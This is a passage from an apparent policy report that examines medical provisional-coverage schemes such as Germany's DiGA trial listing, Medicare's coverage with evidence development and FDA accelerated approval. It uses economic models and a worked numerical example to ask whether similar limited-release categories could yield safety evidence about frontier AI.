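# Provisional deployment categories as a way to gather evidence about AI risks

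## What is a provisional deployment category?

German doctors can prescribe medical apps, and the country's statutory health insurers must pay for some of them before anyone has shown that they help. Orthopy, an app for people with knee injuries, entered the national directory of reimbursable apps on these terms. Insurers spent about €2.06 million on it in its first year. Its maker did not prove a benefit, and in 2025 the regulator removed the app from the directory. According to GKV-Spitzenverband (2026), the insurers' national association, the maker must repay what it received from the thirteenth month onwards but may keep the first year's money.

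A provisional deployment category is a status that lets people use a product for a limited time, on condition that someone collects specified evidence. An authority then decides whether the status should last. The status may be a legal permission, a right to payment or just a billing code. Medicine has decades of experience with all three, so it is the natural place to look before asking whether something similar could produce safety evidence about frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time.

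### The five parts

A complete category has five parts:

1. A limited permission or recognition. People may sell, bill for or use the product, but within stated bounds.
2. A stated question, which names what the authority does not yet know.
3. A data duty, which obliges some party to collect and report evidence on that question.
4. An end date.
5. An exit decision, by which the authority makes the status permanent, extends it or withdraws it.

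The German scheme has all five, at least on paper. Only apps in the lower risk classes can enter on trial. The trial tests whether the app has a "positive healthcare effect", which the regulator, BfArM, explains in *What is a Digital Health Application (DiGA)?* as an improvement in patients' health or in their ability to deal with their disease. The maker must prove this effect within 12 months, or 24 at most, and BfArM then lists the app permanently or removes it.

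Other schemes lack one part or another, and their histories give some idea of what each part is for.

Without a limit on the permission, the product can spread faster than evidence about it accumulates. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces this problem with accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug on early evidence while it still has to complete a further study. Once patients can get the drug on prescription, fewer have reason to join a trial that might randomly assign them a placebo. In its draft guidance *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), the FDA therefore says it may require full enrolment before approval where it expects recruitment to be especially hard afterwards.

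For the other parts, the best evidence comes from Medicare, the US public insurer that mainly serves people over 65. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare, and its *National Coverage Determination Process & Timeline* defines a practice called coverage with evidence development (CED). Under CED, Medicare covers a treatment only inside an approved clinical study or where someone collects additional clinical data. *Coverage With Evidence Development* (Zeitler and colleagues, 2022) reviewed all 27 CED programmes that began between 2005 and 2022.

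Four of the 27, all from the first two years, had no specific question attached. Without one, it is hard to design a study and harder to tell when it has produced an answer. Carotid stenting, which props open a neck artery with a mesh tube, seems to have been one of the four, but CMS still eventually judged the evidence adequate and dropped the study requirement.

Having nobody to collect the data did more damage. Four programmes had no registry or trial, including one that covered home oxygen for cluster headaches. CMS offered coverage in 2011 on condition of a study, but nobody set one up, and ten years later CMS revoked the national decision and left the matter to its regional contractors. Zeitler and colleagues attribute the lack of a study partly to the small commercial gains on offer. In the meantime, patients effectively could not get the treatment, because CMS does not pay under CED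 unless there is a study. Under accelerated approval, by contrast, a drug stays on sale if the promised study stalls, until the FDA acts. Whether a scheme allows or withholds access when data fail to arrive probably matters as much as how strictly it words the duty to provide them.

None of the 27 programmes had a clear timetable for reconsideration, and they lasted from one to sixteen years. Hospitals had to submit data to a registry of implanted heart defibrillators for more than twelve years. An open-ended programme also discourages potential funders of the research, who cannot tell how long they will be paying or what would count as success. CMS has since accepted part of this criticism. In its guidance *Coverage with Evidence Development* (2024), it says such coverage should not last indefinitely, and it plans to re-examine the evidence at a date tied to the completion of an approved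 study. If the study runs late, the re-examination would presumably be delayed too.

An end date alone does not ensure an exit decision, because a status can lapse without anyone judging the product. An authority can also decide on grounds that nobody could have foreseen. Artificial hearts had six CED trials with published results, much like the treatments that graduated to ordinary coverage. But after 13 years, CMS revoked the national decision as "no longer necessary or appropriate", following a manufacturer's request for reconsideration. Zeitler and colleagues compared all six programmes that had ended and found no clear feature that separated the graduations from the revocations. They recommend that CMS write down the criteria for each therapy at the start.

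### Three families

Most medical schemes are one of three types: conditional coverage, temporary billing codes or conditional approvals. The table describes the main American example of each. The billing codes come from Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the code set US clinicians use to describe their services to insurers. The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains CPT. Category III of CPT contains temporary codes for new services, and the AMA publishes the rules for these codes in *CPT® Category III Codes* (2026).

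| Family and example | Who grants the status | What it allows | What data are owed | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional coverage: Medicare's CED (CMS) | CMS, with a federal research agency reviewing the studies | Medicare payment for a treatment within an approved study or registry | Results on health outcomes, public within 12 months of the study's primary completion date | CMS drops the study condition or revokes national coverage |
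| Temporary billing codes: CPT Category III (AMA) | The AMA's CPT Editorial Panel | A code of its own for the service; each insurer decides whether to pay | Clinicians must use the code where it applies; nobody owes a study | Conversion to a permanent code, or archiving, in general after five years unless extended |
| Conditional approvals: accelerated approval (FDA) | The FDA | Sale of a drug for a serious or life-threatening condition | A confirmatory study, with progress reports about every 180 days | The FDA grants traditional approval or withdraws the drug |

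Coverage and billing codes provide payment or recognition, while an approval gives permission to sell. CMS states in its guidance that CED does not duplicate or replace the FDA's judgement of safety and effectiveness. The German scheme also governs coverage. Every app in the directory already carries the CE mark that European law requires of medical devices, so BfArM's removal of orthopy ended insurers' obligation to pay for the app but did not itself ban it. By contrast, a company that loses an accelerated approval loses the right to market the drug for that use. AI developers do not generally depend on health insurers' money or billing codes, so a category that could withhold only those things would have little influence over them.

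Temporary codes fit the five-part definition least well. To get one, a service must be in current or recent use in humans and meet one other condition listed in the AMA's *Criteria for CPT® codes*, such as the support of a single professional adviser or a study protocol approved by an ethics board. A permanent code requires documented clinical efficacy, any FDA clearance the service needs, and use by many practitioners across the country. A temporary code implies no finding on efficacy, safety or coverage, and it isn't tied to a specific question for the evidence to answer. In *How CPT® codes pave the path for AI in clinical practice*, the AMA recommends temporary codes for AI-enabled medical services, arguing that claims filed under them build up a dataset that insurers can later analyse. Each claim shows that someone performed the service, so the claims provide a count, but finding out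 what happened to the patients usually takes other records.

### What the category is not

A provisional category covers a product already in ordinary use, whereas a clinical trial enrols consenting people under a protocol, typically before the product is permitted for general use. Medicare's Coverage with Evidence Development (CED) has features of both. Patients get the treatment by joining a study, and the rules protecting research subjects apply, but Medicare pays for the treatment, which it generally does not do for experimental devices.

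In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator supervises a chosen firm's test of a product under relaxed or tailored rules. The test may well have an end date, but there is usually no question set in advance whose answer decides whether the product stays in use. Often the regulator is trying to learn as much about its own rules as about the product.

Ordinary monitoring after full approval can generate plenty of data, but the product's status does not expire if the data are unfavorable or never arrive. In Germany, a draft ordinance of 2025 would have app makers send BfArM regular figures on how long and how often patients use each app, how satisfied they are and how they rate their health. Those figures would go into the public directory and be used in price negotiations. The trial listing, by contrast, is used to decide whether an app stays in the directory at all.

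In a staged release, a company opens a product to a few users and widens access later, as AI developers often do. The company may ask good questions and stop if the answers are bad, but it chooses the questions and the schedule itself. Unless a law or contract provides otherwise, no outsider can demand the data or block the wider release.

### Kinds of evidence

A registry is a standing database in which hospitals or clinics record the patients who receive a treatment and what happens to them. It can follow large numbers of ordinary patients for years, but by itself it has no comparison group, and patients get better or worse for many reasons besides the treatment. A randomised trial addresses this by assigning the treatment by chance, so the groups should not differ systematically in any other way. CMS accepts either design for CED, depending on the question, and for some devices it has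 accepted studies built on billing claims. It asks sponsors who leave out a comparison group to explain what can still be learned from the study, such as how long an effect lasts or how often adverse events occur.

Trials that wait for deaths or disability can take many years. A surrogate measure is an earlier sign used in place of the outcome that matters, such as tumour shrinkage in place of survival. Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026), in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, stress that a change in the surrogate under treatment must predict a change in the outcome, and that correlation between the two is not enough. Lower LDL cholesterol meets this standard for cardiovascular disease, and the FDA accepts it for full approval. Six-minute walking distance has not met it, although companies use it in developing drugs for several rare diseases. For accelerated approval,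 the FDA requires only that a surrogate be "reasonably likely" to predict benefit. The company must later provide a confirmatory study to show whether the surrogate correctly predicted benefit.

Exposure is the number of users, sessions or miles in which a harm could have occurred. Twenty reported harms amount to a rate of one in a hundred over 2,000 sessions, but one in a hundred thousand over two million. Exposure also limits what a provisional period can reveal. If a harm occurs independently with probability *p* at each use, the chance of at least one case in *n* uses is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a harm that affects one patient in a thousand, a study of 300 patients has about a 26 per cent chance of including at least one case, and a study of 3,000 has about a 95 per cent chance. Someone must still recognise the case when it occurs.

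### Benefit and safety

Most existing schemes test for benefit. BfArM looks for a positive healthcare effect, CMS looks for better health outcomes, and the FDA says confirmatory studies are meant to resolve "residual uncertainty about benefit". These studies also record side effects, and Kaltenboeck and colleagues count safety among the things that must still be confirmed about a drug. But the FDA acknowledges that accelerated approvals generally rest on smaller or shorter trials, which may leave less information about rare or delayed harms. A confirmatory study large enough to show whether a drug works may still be too small to detect such harms.

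Regulators of frontier AI mainly want to know about harm, and the medical precedent only partly applies to that question. A benefit study looks for a named outcome in an expected direction, so if it finds nothing, the product has failed. If a safety study finds nothing, the product may be safe, or the exposure may have been too small, or the harm may be slow to appear or of a kind nobody thought to look for. The people harmed may also not be users. A registry of users would miss someone who was defrauded with the help of an AI model but never had an account with its developer.

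A provisional category protects people only if the provisional period reveals real harms and someone then withdraws or restricts the product. The protection it provides is the probability of revealing a harm (the detection chance) multiplied by the probability that a revealed harm leads to withdrawal or restriction (the removal chance). A scheme that detects half of the serious harms and acts on half of those stops a quarter. Orthopy is a poor guide to either probability, because the German rule removes an app when proof of benefit fails to arrive, whether or not anyone has detected a harm.

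## When does it pay to deploy something in order to learn about it?

Even when a limited release goes well, it exposes the people who use the product during the provisional period to risk. Whether the evidence justifies that risk depends partly on how else one could get it. Some effects emerge through use, which economists call learning by doing. Others emerge through research, testing or the passage of time while the scale of use stays the same, which they call learning by waiting. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) explain in *Technology Speed Limits* that learning by doing can leave society stuck with a dangerous technology in wide use, while learning by waiting delays the benefits of a good one.

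Learning from use and learning from the passage of time can't fully replace each other. Joshua Gans (2024) points out in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that a laboratory can detect an algorithm's direct effects but not how people will adapt to it. A social media algorithm might look harmless in the short term but change behaviour once everyone uses it. But a side effect that takes three years to develop will take that long whether the product has a thousand users or a million. A provisional category allows both kinds of learning because it keeps a product in limited use while time passes.

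Keeping a deployment small while uncertain also has what economists call option value, the value of being able to decide later with better information. This value exists only if the information could change the decision and someone could still act on the new decision. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, models a single company that can deploy an AI system, pilot it or wait. Piloting is better than waiting exactly when what the company learns is worth more than the pilot costs, so uncertainty alone does not justify a pilot. Tewari, who works at a venture capital firm, assumes that the company can drop the pilot and lose only what it spent. That is reasonable for the company's own budget, but the calculation leaves out harm to outsiders, which is not limited to that amount.

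### A worked example

The numbers in this example are constructed to show the reasoning and describe no real product. Suppose a product has a 10 per cent chance of being harmful. At full scale it is worth +100 if it is safe and −1,500 if it is harmful. Releasing it blind is therefore worth

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,500 = −60,

and a ban, worth zero, is better.

Now suppose the authority first allows a pilot at 1 per cent of full scale. In expectation the pilot costs 1 per cent of 60, or 0.6. Afterwards the product expands to full scale unless the authority stops it. Write *d* for the detection chance and *w* for the removal chance, and assume for the moment that the pilot never raises a false alarm. Safe products then always expand, which contributes +90. Harmful ones expand unless the authority both detects the harm and acts on it, which contributes −150(1 − *dw*). The total is

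−0.6 + 90 − 150(1 − *dw*) = −60.6 + 150*dw*.

The pilot is better than a ban only if *dw* exceeds about 0.40. With *d* = 0.8 and *w* = 0.9, it is worth +47.4. With the same detection chance but *w* = 0.3, it is worth −24.6, and even perfect detection would raise that only to −15.6. The law that creates a category does not determine *w*. The best guide to it is what regulators did with earlier products once there was evidence against them.

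The pilot is better than blind release whenever *dw* exceeds 0.004, so anyone who takes unrestricted release as the alternative will almost always favour a pilot. The threshold for preferring a pilot to a ban depends on the chance of harm. If that chance is 20 per cent instead of 10, *dw* has to exceed 0.74. If it is 5 per cent, blind release is worth +20, and a pilot followed by expansion is better than a ban even if nobody learns anything from the pilot.

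The same calculation applies to learning by waiting. Suppose laboratory tests catch a harmful product with probability *L*, and the authority refuses to permit anything it knows to be harmful. Ignoring losses from delay and the expense of testing, this policy is worth −60 + 150*L*. Tests that catch half of harmful products yield +15. A pilot that catches 80 per cent yields −0.6 if the authority removes only half of those caught. Weaker evidence can be worth more if it arrives before release, because the authority then doesn't have to take a product away from its users.

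### Relaxing the assumptions

Real evidence includes false alarms. Suppose the pilot wrongly flags one safe product in five as harmful, and the authority acts on a finding of harm with the same probability *w* whether or not the finding is correct. With *d* = 0.8 and *w* = 0.9, the pilot's value falls from +47.4 to +31.2, and the removal chance needed to beat a ban rises from about 0.51 to 0.59. An authority can raise its detection chance by accepting weaker evidence of harm, but it will then also stop more safe products. On these numbers, an extra percentage point of false alarms is worth accepting only if it raises the detection chance by more than 0.6 of a percentage point.

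Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, cite the US ban on cyclamate sweeteners as a case where a regulator removed a product despite limited evidence of harm from other jurisdictions. They also cite the US ban on thalidomide and the international elimination of CFCs, where precaution averted severe harm.

Late harm causes a different problem. Suppose half of the harms that the pilot would have caught appear only after it ends. The detection chance *d* drops from 0.8 to 0.4, and the pilot is worth −6.6 even with *w* = 0.9. Adding users would not help, but if a second pilot period restores *d* to 0.8, the value recovers to about +42, even after discounting everything that happens one period later by 10 per cent. Extending a small pilot sacrifices little compared with expanding too early, which is a reason to set the end date by how long the suspected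 harm takes to appear.

No extension helps if a harmful product does its full damage at pilot scale. In the example, such a product causes a loss of 1,500 during the pilot. The pilot is then worth 0.9 − 150 = −149.1 in expectation, and expanding the safe products afterwards adds 90. The result is about −59, nearly as bad as blind release, even if the authority detects every harm and always acts. Some AI risks might have this form. If a model could give decisive help to someone designing a biological weapon, one such user would be enough to cause the full harm. Useful evidence about harms like that has to come from tests before release, so how much a limited release can reveal about frontier AI depends heavily on the type of harm.

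The example also treats *d* as a fixed number, although the firm often controls the evidence. Figueroa and colleagues study a regulator who can act only after a product reaches the market. The regulator can fine the firm for a proven harm, or try to ban the product without proof. Such a ban succeeds only with some probability, which represents political and judicial hurdles and has much the same role as *w*. If the regulator would allow the product while its harm is unknown, the firm doesn't investigate, because investigating could only lead to fines. If the regulator would ban it, the firm has a reason to investigate, but maximal fines on any harm it reveals would take away all the profit from doing so. Rules that lead the regulator to make efficient decisions therefore leave the firm with no incentive to investigate. By this reasoning, developers provide more evidence under a provisional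 category if they lose permission when data are missing and keep some of their profit when they disclose a manageable harm.

### Does learning need use?

Economists who model the regulation of AI disagree about where evidence about its risks comes from, and this explains much of their disagreement about how fast to deploy it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that the evidence comes with time alone. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If the disaster happens, a sector using the technology may be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated probability that one is coming, and the number of sectors that have switched doesn't affect how fast that probability falls.

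Because society learns nothing from using the technology, the only reason to adopt it early is the immediate gain, while the risk of being unable to switch back is a reason to wait. The best path starts slowly and accelerates once society is fairly confident that no disaster is coming. In one numerical illustration, the initial chance of a disaster is 20 per cent, a disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance that one is coming falls to about 8 per cent. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year and the old one by 2 per cent.

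In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly. If it improves by 3.8 per cent a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years. This is partly because they assume that damage grows with the technology's capabilities. Faster growth also raises the value of the distant future, so a short delay matters less. The effect reverses in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge how much their results depend on their assumptions, and they name learning through early adoption as a subject for future work.

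Someone usually has to do research during the wait, so waiting is also less passive than it looks in such a model. Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates how productive that research must be for a frontier AI developer that has to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and can delay by at most a year. In his scenario, which draws on the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, safety research must cut the final model's risk by a factor of about 57. With all computing power devoted to safety, this takes at least 17.2 of the 30 months available. If the research is less than 57 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can meet both limits, and nobody has measured its productivity in these terms. The research in Gan's scenario makes models safer, while waiting in Acemoglu and Lensman's model only reveals how dangerous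 the technology already was, and a real delay could do both or neither.

Gans assumes the opposite, that harm can be discovered only through use. In his two-period model, if the technology is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of possible adoption that has taken place. When adoption is reversible, learning is therefore a reason to adopt sooner. In an illustrative case, the technology brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if harmful, damage of 5, and the second period counts for 90 per cent as much as the first. Society should then adopt only if the chance of harm is below 20 per cent without learning, but up to about 32 per cent with it, because it can stop after one period if the harm appears.

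Gans finds more mixed results when adoption is irreversible. If a planner expects the technology to do more good than harm, the prospect of learning should lead her to adopt less of it at first. She may still want some early adoption to gather evidence if she expects more harm than good, provided she is not too pessimistic.

### How much can a small release reveal?

In Gans's model, the chance of detecting harm is proportional to the scale of adoption. When adoption is reversible, the planner therefore does best by adopting fully or not at all, rather than running a pilot. Under this assumption, a 1 per cent pilot in the worked example has a 1 per cent chance of detecting the harm, which makes it worth about −59 even if removal is certain.

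*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) reaches a different answer, largely because it assumes that the first users are the most informative. In its model, the chance that a test produces information is (*n*/*κ*)^*α*, where *n* is the number of users, *κ* is the number needed for certainty, and *α* is less than one. Even if certainty requires the whole population, a test on 1 per cent of people has a 10 per cent chance of producing information when *α* is 0.5, and a 63 per cent chance when *α* is 0.1. Under this assumption, limited testing is the best policy whenever uncertainty about harm to others is high enough.

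Which assumption is closer to the truth probably depends on how common the harm is. If a harm occurs in one session in a thousand, a few thousand sessions will usually include a case, so further sessions add little. If it occurs in one session in a million, 10,000 sessions have about a 1 per cent chance of including a case and 20,000 have about a 2 per cent chance, so the chance of finding it rises in almost exactly a straight line, as Gans assumes. Small pilots are therefore good at finding common harms, but finding rare ones through use requires the large scale that pilots are supposed to avoid.

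Guerreiro and colleagues also explain why a regulator should limit the number of users directly instead of taxing harm. In their model, developers are more optimistic about the risks than society is, and the regulator cannot observe how optimistic. A tax on realised damage deters developers too little, because they expect to pay little. A tax based on expected damage would have to correct for each developer's beliefs, and developers would pretend to be pessimists to get a lower rate. A two-stage rule avoids the problem. The regulator caps the number of users during the test, then permits full release or orders withdrawal depending on the results. This is close to a provisional category, but it assumes that the regulator faces no obstacle to ordering withdrawal, which corresponds to *w* = 1 in the worked example.

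It also assumes that a release can be undone. If it cannot, Guerreiro and colleagues find that the two stages become one, and the regulator allows or forbids the product at the start. That conclusion depends a good deal on how they model irreversibility. They give the second period no weight, so information that arrives by then has no use. In Gans's model, the early users are stuck with the technology, but society can still decide whether to add more users, and a partial release is sometimes best.

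### Speed limits and follow-through

Koh and Sanguanmoo build their model around that possibility. In each period, a firm chooses how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale back. Evidence arrives both as the scale grows and as time passes. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, and possibly far more. It is also more willing to take risks than society is, either because others bear part of the harm or because it captures a disproportionate share of the gains.

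They propose an adaptive speed limit. In each period, the regulator caps the scale of the technology, revising the cap as evidence comes in. The firm can operate freely below the cap, without tax or penalty. The regulator sets each cap at the scale she would choose if she controlled the technology herself and had only her own information.

Their first theorem states that no other rule offers a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm privately learns and however strong its taste for risk. The firm might know nothing that the regulator does not, and in that case no rule can do better than the regulator steering the technology herself. No rule can therefore guarantee more than her own steering would achieve. The cap matches that guarantee because the firm's freedom below it never makes society worse off. The firm can depart from the cap only by going slower. Since it likes risk more than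 society does, society would also want to hold back whenever the firm does, and going slowly keeps open the chance to stop if worse news arrives.

Taxes do not generally give this protection. An earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), describes the worst case for a simple proportional tax on research and development. The firm learns nothing for a while. After that, bad news could arrive at any moment, but as long as none does, the firm is exactly indifferent between stopping and continuing.

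Other rules can match the speed limit's guarantee. The second theorem shows that, when the technology can take only a finite number of scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule with the best guarantee that the regulator will never have reason to abandon. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this time-consistency, meaning that at every later point, whatever has happened so far, no replacement rule would do at least as well in every possible case and better in some.

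This matters because firms plan around what they expect a regulator to do. If a rule depends on a future step that the regulator will not want to take, the firm can discount it today. Koh and Sanguanmoo describe three ways in which follow-through can fail:

- A firm that knows the rule may change can stop or press on simply to influence the next version.
- As the regulator learns more, she may rule out the very case that justified part of the rule, and then has no reason to keep that part.
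- Once the technology has grown, she may no longer gain anything by doing what she announced.

A rule could refund some of a firm's earlier charges as it expands towards the cap. But when the refunds came due, the regulator would prefer to cancel them, because a firm with private doubts would then stop expanding sooner. A plain cap avoids this problem because it involves no promised refunds.

These results depend on deployment being irreversible. If a firm could scale a technology back as easily as it had expanded it, society could expand its use, watch what happened and scale back if necessary, so caution today would not preserve any options for later. In the model, nobody can scale back, so the only decision is whether to expand further. Under the speed limit, the regulator only has to withhold permission for further expansion, and never has to take back what people already have. Under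 accelerated approval, by contrast, a drug is already on general sale and the FDA has to act to remove it.

In the worked example with *d* = 0.8, the policy is worth +58.2 if the authority can never recall the 1 per cent pilot but can always refuse to expand it. This figure assumes that detected harms continue at pilot scale after the pilot. The policy is worth less, +47.4, if the authority removes 90 per cent of the harmful products it detects, because the remaining 10 per cent go on to full scale.

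But the theorem assumes a regulator who wants what is best for society. It does not show that a real agency would keep a cap in place despite lobbying or pressure from users who want access. Keeping decisions open is also not always best. In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024) identify conditions under which a regulator of activities that are costly to undo should commit in advance not to re-evaluate. The guarantee also depends on the regulator's own information, and a regulator who learns little from the early stages will set the cap badly. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open what the limits should be, who should set them and how anyone would monitor them.

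## What have conditional Medicare coverage and temporary billing codes produced?

Two decades of coverage with evidence development (CED) have produced plenty of data but few final decisions. Temporary billing codes carry lighter requirements than CED and mostly produce a count of how often clinicians perform a service.

### How a treatment enters and leaves CED

By law, Medicare may generally pay only for care that is "reasonable and necessary" for diagnosing or treating illness or injury. FDA approval does not settle whether a treatment meets this standard. The trials behind an approval often include few people who are old or have several diseases, and they may measure a laboratory value rather than survival or quality of life, which CMS wants to know about. If the evidence is promising but insufficient to meet the standard, CMS can use an exception in the same statute, which lets Medicare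 pay for whatever is reasonable and necessary to carry out certain federally supported research. CMS relies mainly on this exception for CED, so legally it covers the treatment as part of the research.

CED begins with a national coverage determination, a ruling that applies to Medicare patients nationwide. Regional contractors make most coverage decisions, so national ones are rare. Anyone may request one, and CMS can also open a review itself. CMS then has six months to publish a proposal, or nine if it commissions an outside review of the evidence. After 30 days of public comment, it has 60 days to issue the final decision.

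If the decision includes CED, it should name the questions that CMS wants answered. A sponsor, such as a manufacturer, university or professional society, must then volunteer to run a study. Under the 2024 guidance, the sponsor commits to a schedule of milestones and agrees with CMS and its partner research agency on how large an improvement would count as success. Once CMS approves the study, Medicare pays for the patients who join it. Patients can decline to join, but they then have to find another way to pay.

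The cycle is complete when CMS removes the requirement to take part in a study, which takes a second national decision. Any member of the public may ask for this reconsideration. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, divides the process into 16 steps in *National Coverage Determinations Are Generally Timely, but Improvements Are Needed* (2025). Deadlines cover only the steps from the opening of an analysis to the final decision, and CMS met them in 44 of the 53 analyses it finished between October 2012 and February 2025. No deadline applies to approving a CED study or reviewing its findings, and CMS has not published its criteria for deciding which requests to take up first, so a sponsor with finished results cannot tell when CMS will open an analysis.

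### What 27 programmes produced

To find out what CED had produced, Zeitler and colleagues listed every programme since 2005 and had CMS's coverage staff check the list. They searched for each programme's results in the federal trial register, then medical journals, then the websites of manufacturers and professional societies. Finally, they asked CMS whether they had missed anything.

Of the 27 programmes, 23 had at least one registry or trial, and 20 of those 23 had some public results. A single publication was enough to count, even for programmes with more than 30 approved studies. In its 2024 guidance, CMS reported that it had approved over 120 studies and five national registries, but that only 42 of the studies had generated evidence, on 14 topics. Some of the rest were presumably still running.

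The programmes produced data more often than decisions. In four of the 27 (three by CMS's own count), CMS judged the evidence adequate and dropped the study requirement after 4 to 12 years, while keeping national coverage. It revoked the national coverage decision in two more, after 10 and 13 years. The other 21 were still open when Zeitler and colleagues published their review in 2022.

A seventh programme, for brain scans that detect the amyloid protein associated with Alzheimer's disease, ended in 2023. AuntMinnie's *CMS lifts limit on amyloid PET coverage* reports that CMS revoked the national decision limiting coverage after the FDA approved the first drugs that target amyloid. Doctors needed the scans to choose patients for those drugs, so the reason to end the programme came at least partly from outside it.

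When CMS revoked the national decisions on artificial hearts, home oxygen and amyloid scans, it left coverage to its regional contractors, who could still pay, so none of these revocations was a removal. Revocation made the scans easier to get. None of the seven endings was a national refusal to pay based on studies that found harm or no benefit. One reason may be that CMS reserves CED for treatments it already considers promising, so outright failures should be uncommon. Even so, the record provides almost no basis for estimating the chance of removal.

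Medicare's handling of lung volume reduction surgery in the 1990s, before CED formally existed, is more informative. Medicare paid for the operation, which removes diseased lung tissue from people with emphysema, only for patients in a randomised trial. *Patients at High Risk of Death after Lung-Volume–Reduction Surgery* (National Emphysema Treatment Trial Research Group, 2001) reported that 16 per cent of 69 patients with especially poor lung function died within 30 days of the operation, compared with none of 70 similar patients who received only medical treatment. The trial stopped enrolling such patients, and Medicare later excluded them when it widened coverage. Conditional payment revealed a serious harm in this case, and Medicare acted on it, but the trial had a comparison group and Medicare patients could not easily get the operation outside it.

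### Defibrillators and home oxygen

Medicare had nearly everything it needed to make a data requirement work for implantable defibrillators, which deliver a shock when the heart falls into a dangerous rhythm. In 2005 it extended coverage to people who had never had such a rhythm but were at high risk of one, and it required hospitals to report the implants to a registry. The few manufacturers each stood to gain a large new market. Cardiologists also wanted answers to the open questions about the implants, and their professional college had the means to run the registry.

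The registry produced useful evidence about clinical practice. *Non–Evidence-Based ICD Implantations in the United States* (Al-Khatib et al., 2011) used it to examine 111,707 implants and found that 22.5 per cent fell outside the criteria in professional guidelines. Of the patients who received those implants, 0.57 per cent died in hospital, compared with 0.18 per cent of the others. The patients outside the criteria were sicker on average, so the device may not explain the difference. Because the registry had no comparison group, it could not show how long these patients would have lived without an implant.

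According to Zeitler and colleagues, the registry never became a systematic part of hospitals' ordinary work, so collecting the data remained a substantial burden for those that participated. When CMS dropped the condition in 2018, these hospitals had a strong reason to stop contributing. A registry can lose its contributors when payment no longer depends on taking part, even though an implant may stay in a patient's body for years afterwards.

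Home oxygen for cluster headache had none of these advantages, and nobody ever set up a study of it. In its 2021 reconsideration, CMS conceded that the study requirements were "challenging to implement for this treatment due to patient characteristics and care setting". Zeitler and colleagues add that researchers had too little doubt about the treatment, which makes it hard to justify giving some patients a placebo. There was also little money to be made, and it was spread over many suppliers.

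Unlike the oxygen suppliers, the defibrillator makers had a market to win. Frontier AI developers look more like the defibrillator makers, since there are few of them and they have a great deal to gain from permission to sell. They could probably afford required data collection. It is less clear whether they would collect evidence that might count against them, because the defibrillator companies' interest was in widening use.

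### The dispute over Alzheimer's drugs

Medicare's most contested use of CED began in April 2022 and concerns antibodies that clear amyloid from the brain. The FDA had approved the first of them, aducanumab, based on its effect on amyloid, a surrogate measure. CMS decided that Medicare would pay for a drug approved on that basis only if the patient was in a randomised trial. For drugs approved on direct evidence of clinical benefit, it would also accept other prospective comparative studies, including registry-based ones.

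Opposition was immediate. In its *Final and Formal Request for Reconsideration of National Coverage Determination* (2022), the Alzheimer's Association, the main US charity for the disease, asked CMS to drop CED for the whole class. CMS (2023) refused two months later, saying that no evidence yet met its criteria for reopening the decision. On 6 July 2023 the FDA gave lecanemab (Leqembi) traditional approval based on a clinical outcome, and CMS opened a national registry the same day. Cathy Kelly points out in *Broader Medicare Coverage For Leqembi Begins As CMS-Backed Registry Opens For Business* that Medicare had never before made coverage of a traditionally approved drug conditional on more evidence.

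CMS wanted studies of such drugs to show whether they meaningfully slow the decline of thinking and daily function in ordinary practice, whether their benefits, and harms such as brain swelling and bleeding, vary with the patient, clinician or setting, and how these effects change over time.

To keep the burden low, CMS made participation free and the form short. According to a CMS (2023) fact sheet, clinicians report information including the patient's diagnosis, use of blood thinners, amyloid test result and which antibody the patient is taking. They submit data at the first treatment and then every six months for up to two years, according to CMS's *Monoclonal Antibodies Directed Against Amyloid for the Treatment of Alzheimer's Disease (AD)*. Pink Sheet's *Medicare's Alzheimer's Drug Registry* warned that such a short form could make some of the research questions hard to answer. The registry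 includes only patients on treatment, so researchers must find a comparison group elsewhere, and its two-year limit on follow-up means it cannot show later effects.

CMS approved three other studies, sponsored by Emory University, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center and the Alzheimer's Association. The association therefore runs one of the qualifying registries while opposing the rule that sends patients to it. The registry's first results came in late 2025, when more than 3,600 patients had enrolled. The Alzheimer's Association (2025) reported that safety and effectiveness in over 600 patients taking the drugs were consistent with the clinical trials. This is reassuring about common side effects in the participating clinics, but a group of 600 has only about a 45 per cent chance of including even one case of a harm that affects one patient in a thousand.

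The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. The association's advocacy arm, the Alzheimer's Impact Movement, calls registries important tools but considers requiring them for coverage an unnecessary barrier. The National Center for Health Research's *NCHR Written Public Comment to Advisory Council on Alzheimer's Research* supports the requirement because the drugs carry serious risks and doctors need to know which patients are likely to benefit on balance. The main question is therefore whether enough clinics would report if they weren't required to. The defibrillator registry gives some reason for doubt, although an Alzheimer's registry that fitted into normal clinic work might keep more of its members.

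The condition was still in force in August 2026, when federal officials presented the three questions and four approved studies to an advisory council. The slides (Hodes, Buracchio and Ling, 2026, *The Federal Role in Bringing Breakthrough Treatments to Patients*) give no date for a new decision. Four days after the meeting, another advocacy group, the Partnership to Fight Chronic Disease, asked CMS in a letter to remove the registry requirements, according to Targeted News Service.

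### Does CED widen access or restrict it?

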